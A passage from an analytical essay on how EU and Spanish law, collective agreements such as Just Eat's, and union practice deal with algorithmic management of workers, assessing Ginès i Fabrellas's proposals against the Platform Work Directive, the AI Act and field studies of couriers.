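Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive comes closest to what Ginès proposes. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with the involvement of worker representatives, how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. The directive is also more specific than Ginès about human oversight. Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and only a person may decide to close a worker's account.

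But platforms carry out the evaluation themselves, whereas she proposes an independent audit. The evaluation also does not cover banks, warehouses or other conventional employers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. At the June conference in Valencia, Todolí and others spoke in a session on how Spain should do so.

The AI Act applies to conventional employers too, and it classes most AI for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Ginès considers three of its provisions:

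- **Article 13** requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough to interpret, and to supply instructions that describe their characteristics, capabilities and limitations.
- **Article 26** requires employers to tell workers and their representatives that they are using such a system.
- **Article 86** entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and may harm a person's health, safety or fundamental rights.

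The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment.

Ginès calls the Act partial because it does not specify what information companies must give workers, and because representatives learn only that the employer uses a system, not what its characteristics are. This criticism is fair with regard to representatives. Article 86 is more useful to individuals, since it also covers decisions in which a person took part and so fills some of the gap left by the GDPR. But it only explains one decision after it has been made. A woman rejected in the invented example could find out which elements counted against her, but not that the software had passed men at twice the rate of women.

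## Consultation, collective bargaining and banned technologies, 2023–2026

A delegate who knows how much weight a program gives each variable still has no say in whether the company uses it. Ginès takes up this problem in her slides for CCOO's training course, where she relies on a consultation right already in Spanish law and on collective agreements. (The title slide carries the date 22 November 2024, but the slides call the Platform Work Directive a proposal. The EU had adopted it on 23 October, so she probably wrote that part earlier.)

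### Consultation before the system arrives

Ginès i Fabrellas relies on the duty to consult in Article 64.5 of the Workers' Statute, which Todolí had also considered. She argues that introducing an automated decision system is itself a "relevant change" in the organisation of work, so employers should tell workers' representatives about it beforehand.

Consultation gives workers' representatives more than the information right in Article 64.4(d). They can meet management, give an opinion and get a reasoned reply, early enough for the company to know their view when it makes or carries out the decision. The company can still reject their advice.

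The argument works well for software that assigns shifts or sets the pace of deliveries. It is weaker for a program that ranks CVs, since the work of existing staff changes little. Unions have a second argument for some systems, because Article 64.5 also lets the works council give an opinion before an employer introduces or revises systems for organising and monitoring work, time studies or bonus schemes. That should cover a program that times couriers, even if it only takes over timing that a supervisor used to do by hand, but it does not obviously cover hiring software.

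### What collective agreements should add

Ginès wants companies to negotiate an algorithmic system and its variables with the union before introducing it. She also wants collective agreements to set out which technologies a company may and may not use, specify exactly what information representatives receive, and require the company to carry out audits. The slides give these points only as headings, but the Deliveroo case from Bologna shows why the variables matter. With a right to information, riders' representatives would have learned that the score penalised absence, and in a negotiation they could have asked the company to leave out justified absences.

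Employers accept in general terms that collective bargaining should cover AI. In May 2023 the employers' associations CEOE and CEPYME signed a national agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT, in which they asked negotiators to set criteria for the appropriate use of AI, according to *Country Report Spain* (Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues, 2025). CCOO had already gone further in banking, where it suspected that algorithms were influencing collective layoffs and secured a right for staff not to be subject to algorithmic decisions, according to *Algorithmic management and democracy at work in Spain* (Godino, Junte and Molina, 2024).

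The most detailed clause on delivery work is Article 68 of the agreement that Just Eat, a food-delivery platform, signed with CCOO and UGT in December 2021. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues describe its main terms:

- Just Eat must tell representatives the parameters, data and programming rules of any system that might affect working conditions. This includes the information it uses to organise couriers' work, such as their type of contract, contracted hours, schedule preferences and previous days off.
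- The company must ensure human oversight of automated decisions, and its systems may not use data that could lead to violations of fundamental rights, such as gender or nationality.
- Couriers must know whether they are communicating with a person or a chatbot, and the company may not use a chatbot conversation to discipline them.
- A joint "algorithm committee", with two members from the company and two from the unions, handles the information.

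This largely meets Ginès's demand for precise information. It also limits the data that the software may use, although other data can still act as a proxy for gender when gender is left out. But these terms do not oblige Just Eat to negotiate the variables, so the company could change a courier's score as long as it told the committee. They also do not expressly require an independent audit. A union representative told a researcher that the committee would audit every operation involving algorithms, so the terms' effect depends a good deal on what its members do.

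### Technologies Ginès would ban

Ginès would ban some systems outright instead of leaving them to negotiation. She told Esade that employers should not be allowed to use "highly invasive or discriminatory technology such as facial or emotion recognition". Canòdrom's *Algorithms that dress up like bosses*, an account of a Barcelona panel she took part in, adds the analysis of mental states to the list. She warned there that software can infer a person's politics, religion or even happiness from social media likes. The discussion also covered facial recognition systems that told Asian users to open their eyes wider. Better software could correct that kind of error, but it would make the privacy problem worse.

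The AI Act already does part of what Ginès wants. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a program that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails probably falls outside the ban. The Act also doesn't treat tiredness as an emotion. A ban on analysing mental states could cover both mood-guessing from emails and the detection of tiredness, but Ginès would then have to decide whether to make an exception for a camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep.

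The Act has no general ban on facial recognition at work, for example to clock staff in, so the main limits on employers are the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data. A collective agreement could ban it, which is one practical use for Ginès's list of prohibited technologies.

Her most far-reaching proposal is to prohibit non-transparent algorithms in employment. If "non-transparent" means the employer refuses to disclose the criteria, the ban adds a strong sanction to the duty to inform. If it means nobody can explain the model's individual results, the ban would rule out much of the software that learns from data. Ginès's call in Barcelona for "more straightforward models" suggests she has some sympathy for the wider ban. But in the Labour Ministry guide she co-wrote, companies are only asked to disclose that they use a "black box", which implies that they may use one.

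The wider ban is in tension with her demand for outcome statistics. If figures for each stage of a selection can reveal discrimination, an employer could keep a model that nobody can explain and use those figures to show that it treats women and men alike. The statistics would still be needed under the ban, because a transparent program can also discriminate.

Statistics do not help much, though, when one person needs reasons for a decision. A courier can't contest a dismissal using the average scores of men and women. A narrower ban would make more sense. It would stop employers from using unexplainable models to discipline or dismiss people, but let them use such models to forecast how many couriers they will need on a Friday evening. Where a forecast affected people's hours, workers' representatives could monitor the results.

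### How unions have used their rights

Representatives have had a right to information on algorithms since August 2021, and the early evidence on how they use it is discouraging. In *An incomplete double movement*, Vieira (2025) studied food couriers in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia from July 2022 to January 2024. Vieira interviewed 21 couriers, six dispatchers, seven union leaders and two labour inspectors, most of them twice, and spent 66 hours observing couriers where they gathered between orders. The couriers worked, or had recently worked, for Just Eat or Uber Eats.

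By the end of the study, no union had asked for information on the Uber Eats algorithm. Union leaders told Vieira that they had more pressing problems, such as equipment and incorrect payslips, and felt unprepared for such a technical discussion. One labour inspector had received no complaints, instructions or training on the subject and said, "I wouldn't know what to do". Eighteen months later, a second inspector reported that nothing had changed.

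Vieira describes the legal right as access to source code, which is more than Article 64.4(d) gives. If union leaders understood it the same way, they may have overestimated the expertise they needed, since a delegate can ask which factors count towards a courier's score, and how much, without being able to read code.

Couriers had good reason to want to know how the software assigned orders, since they could be penalised for making too few deliveries but had no control over how many orders they received. Uber Eats expected at least two deliveries an hour and no unjustified refusals, and some of its subcontractors also enforced a seven-minute limit for handing over an order. Falling short could lead to a "strike", usually with a fine, and several strikes could lead to dismissal. The subcontractors' dispatchers told couriers, and later Vieira, that they did not know how orders were assigned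 either.

This is a serious problem for Ginès's bargaining agenda. Uber Eats referred unions to the subcontractors that employed its couriers, and by January 2024 none of these subcontractors had signed a collective agreement with the unions. Even if one had, it could hardly have negotiated the variables of an algorithm it neither understood nor controlled. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work for a platform through an intermediary. Where the directive does not apply, a union would need the company that controls the software to join the negotiations, or at least a supply contract that obliges that company to explain the system and make changes.

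Just Eat employed its couriers directly, but Vieira found that by January 2024 it had still taken no steps to set up the algorithm committee and the unions had not pressed the matter. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues write in one place that the committee did not yet exist and in another that it existed but had not started work. Either way, it had achieved nothing by May 2025, more than three years after the agreement. In January 2025 Just Eat and the unions extended the agreement and put the committee's creation back on the list of matters to negotiate.

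Their research, part of a European project called GDPoweR, also tested whether workers could get the information individually. During 2024, couriers and ride-hailing drivers sent companies 32 requests for their personal data and received ten replies. Some requests went unanswered because of mistakes in sending or receiving them, so the figures do not measure how often companies refuse. Fear of reprisals discouraged many workers from taking part, and the researchers tried to recruit union delegates and works council members because they had more protection. They concluded that using representatives' collective right to information was the better approach, which supports Ginès's emphasis on that right.

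The replies show what workers could do with better data. The researchers used one Just Eat courier's records to check compliance with the collective agreement's limits on working time. The courier's scheduled shifts stayed within the nine-hour daily maximum and allowed the required 12 hours of rest between one day and the next. However, the clock-in records showed that late finishes and early starts sometimes cut the rest to ten hours. The comparison covers only one courier, but it would have been impossible without the records.

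Bargaining can also strengthen an algorithm's control over workers. The researchers reviewed collective agreements for the companies that employ Uber and Cabify drivers and found no provisions on algorithms or workers' data. Riders once feared that refusing an order would lower their score, but several of these agreements make refusing a job a disciplinary offence. Under the 2025 agreement for Andalusia, three unjustified refusals in a month are a minor offence and seven are a very serious one. The unions CCOO and UGT both signed an agreement with similar rules at the VECTTOR group, which operates in Seville and Málaga.

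The most encouraging example comes from a factory that makes trains, trams and metros. For a European project called INCODING, Godino and colleagues compared the factory with a large food-delivery platform. Both companies used software to compare the time a worker took with a standard time. At the factory, the results counted towards productivity bonuses, which the union had for years ensured went to workers collectively. The delivery company used its results to discipline individual couriers, which set colleagues against one another and made it harder for them to organise.

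The researchers attribute much of the difference to the strength of the unions. That is plausible, but the two workplaces also differ in skills, technology and how much freedom workers have, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of union strength. The unnamed delivery company closely resembles Just Eat. If it is Just Eat, all three projects describe the same young works council, and together they provide less evidence about Spanish employers than three separate studies would.

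### Power over the design

Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers gain no real influence when they learn about a system shortly before the company installs it. They want collective bargaining to cover whether companies introduce a system and how they design it. This is a fair criticism of information rights, and even of consultation under Article 64.5, since an employer can hear workers' views and then install the software anyway.

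Ginès's demand for prior negotiation addresses the criticism in principle, but a union needs enough bargaining power to win such a clause and enough people to make it work. Unions may find it easier to start as the one at the train factory did. It protected workers by negotiating what the company did with the measurements, which did not require understanding the software in detail. Delivery unions could similarly refuse to accept an automated time record as grounds for dismissal.

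Unions would still need technical help to negotiate variables. Godino and colleagues recommend that Spanish law let works councils call in outside experts, as laws elsewhere in Europe do. Ginès's slides mention audits but not this right, which audits can't replace. An auditor can report that a system disadvantages part-time staff, but the union may still need an adviser to help it work out what to ask for instead.

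Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality without sacrificing productivity gains. The result counts against the idea that companies must give up the benefits of the technology if they involve workers. It does not settle whether negotiation would slow employers down, as they may worry, because three firms are too few and consultation leaves the final decision with the employer.

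### A law for every workplace

Workers with weak unions, or none, cannot depend on bargaining, so they need minimum legal rights. The Platform Work Directive gives such rights only to people who work through platforms. An October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano found that 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. The figure includes AI in general, so it does not show how many manage staff by algorithm, but 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

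The two scholars want an EU law that covers all sectors. It would prohibit intrusive surveillance, give workers a right to independent human review, and require employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use. Employers would stay responsible for software they buy and would have to suspend harmful systems. The duty to suspend would fill a gap in Ginès's proposals on audits.

The European Parliament has asked for action, though how firmly is disputed. Its employment committee wanted to ban employers from tracking workers' location outside working hours and from using data about union activity, according to SCL's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management at work*. The full Parliament then passed the resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

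Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, that the resolution called for a directive. But on the day of the vote, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI in the workplace* that members had removed the call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. According to the official summary of the resolution, the Parliament still asked the Commission for a "proposal", which could mean a binding law or something weaker.

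The Commission used the ambiguity. In its March 2026 reply, it welcomed the resolution and noted the request but did not commit to legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. The same month, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management. The EESC (2026) described the opinion as a roadmap for using AI to strengthen workers' rights and improve job quality while keeping Europe competitive.

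Algorithmic management is one of five areas that the European Commission is considering for a Quality Jobs Act. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the Commission invited employers and unions to comment by 28 September on how to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. The European Trade Union Confederation called for binding law and objected that the Commission often listed non-legislative measures among its options, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warned that too much regulation could harm competitiveness, according to Pape.

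According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu still hoped at the end of November 2026 that the Commission would adopt the Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. If that chapter takes the form of a directive, Parliament and the member states will have to agree on the text, and national governments will then need time to put it into their own law.
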